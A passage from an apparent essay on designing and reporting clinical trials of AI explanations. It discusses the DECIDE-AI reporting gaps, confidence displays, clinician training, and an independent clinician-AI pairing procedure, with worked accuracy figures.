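These requirements would help readers understand a trial of explanations, but a trial could meet all of them without testing whether the explanation was faithful. The guideline's glossary defines a heat map as showing the pixels with the greatest influence on the prediction, which assumes that the map is faithful. Liu and colleagues ask for an analysis of the AI's errors, but not for a comparison of how often clinicians accepted those errors with and without the explanation.

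*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces part of the DECIDE-AI checklist, under which researchers should describe the intended users and how the system will fit into care. The checklist's developers considered an item on whether people can interpret the output but left it out because a system's clinical value may not depend on interpretability, according to the news summary *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*. They also left out trust because there is no accepted way to measure it. Both decisions are sensible for a minimum standard covering all kinds of AI. But researchers who test an explanation should report more, including the exact explanations clinicians saw, any tests of faithfulness, and how often clinicians accepted right and wrong advice in each group.

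### Comparing explanations with other remedies

The study should also test some alternatives to explanations, since a hospital could use those to help clinicians catch more errors. One is to replace the explanation with an estimate of how likely the AI is to be right. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of such displays. In one, clinicians diagnosed more accurately when they saw the AI's level of certainty, but did worse when the AI was highly certain, possibly because of automation bias. The estimates would have to be well calibrated for the study to test this option fairly.

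Researchers could also vary training independently of the explanation to see whether clinicians need training to use explanations well. In Jackson's review, teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust in it, and the studies that examined knowledge of AI found that such knowledge either made no difference to decisions or made them worse. Practice at recognising a specific model's failures might work better than general lessons, but a trial would have to test this.

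The most radical option is to withhold the AI's advice from the clinician. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a clinician and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second clinician decides without seeing the AI's advice. Nobody has to judge whether the AI's advice is good, so it does not need to be explained.

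If there are two possible diagnoses and all errors are independent, this procedure is correct whenever at least two of the three judges are right. Suppose each clinician is right 75% of the time and the AI 80%. The combined accuracy is

0.75 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.75 ≈ 86%

The three terms are the chances that the first clinician and the AI are both right, that only the first clinician is right and the second agrees with her, and that only the AI is right and the second clinician agrees with it. The gain is smaller in practice because people and AI often fail on the same difficult cases.

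Berger and colleagues tested the idea on ten existing datasets, four of them medical, by pairing people's unaided answers with the AI's. In all ten, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of about 4.5 points. Pairing also beat explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, was about equal in two and did worse in three. All three worse results came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people did little better than guessing. On data from Chanda's dermatologists, pairing was about three points more accurate than advice, whereas adding explanations to the advice brought no improvement.

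However, the procedure is worse at stopping the AI's errors. Compared with unexplained advice, it was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. In the example above, clinicians working alone would be right in 75% of the cases the AI gets wrong, but the procedure would be right only when both clinicians were, which happens in 0.75² = 56% of those cases. On the reported averages, the procedure improves overall accuracy if the AI is right in more than about 53% of cases, but it would be a poor choice where the AI's errors are especially dangerous.

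The procedure also needs more staff. A second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the people who received advice worked alone. Some of the advantage may come from having another opinion. A fair trial would give clinicians who receive explained advice a second reader equally often. It would also tell the first clinician how the procedure works, because she may take less care if she knows a colleague will settle any disagreement.
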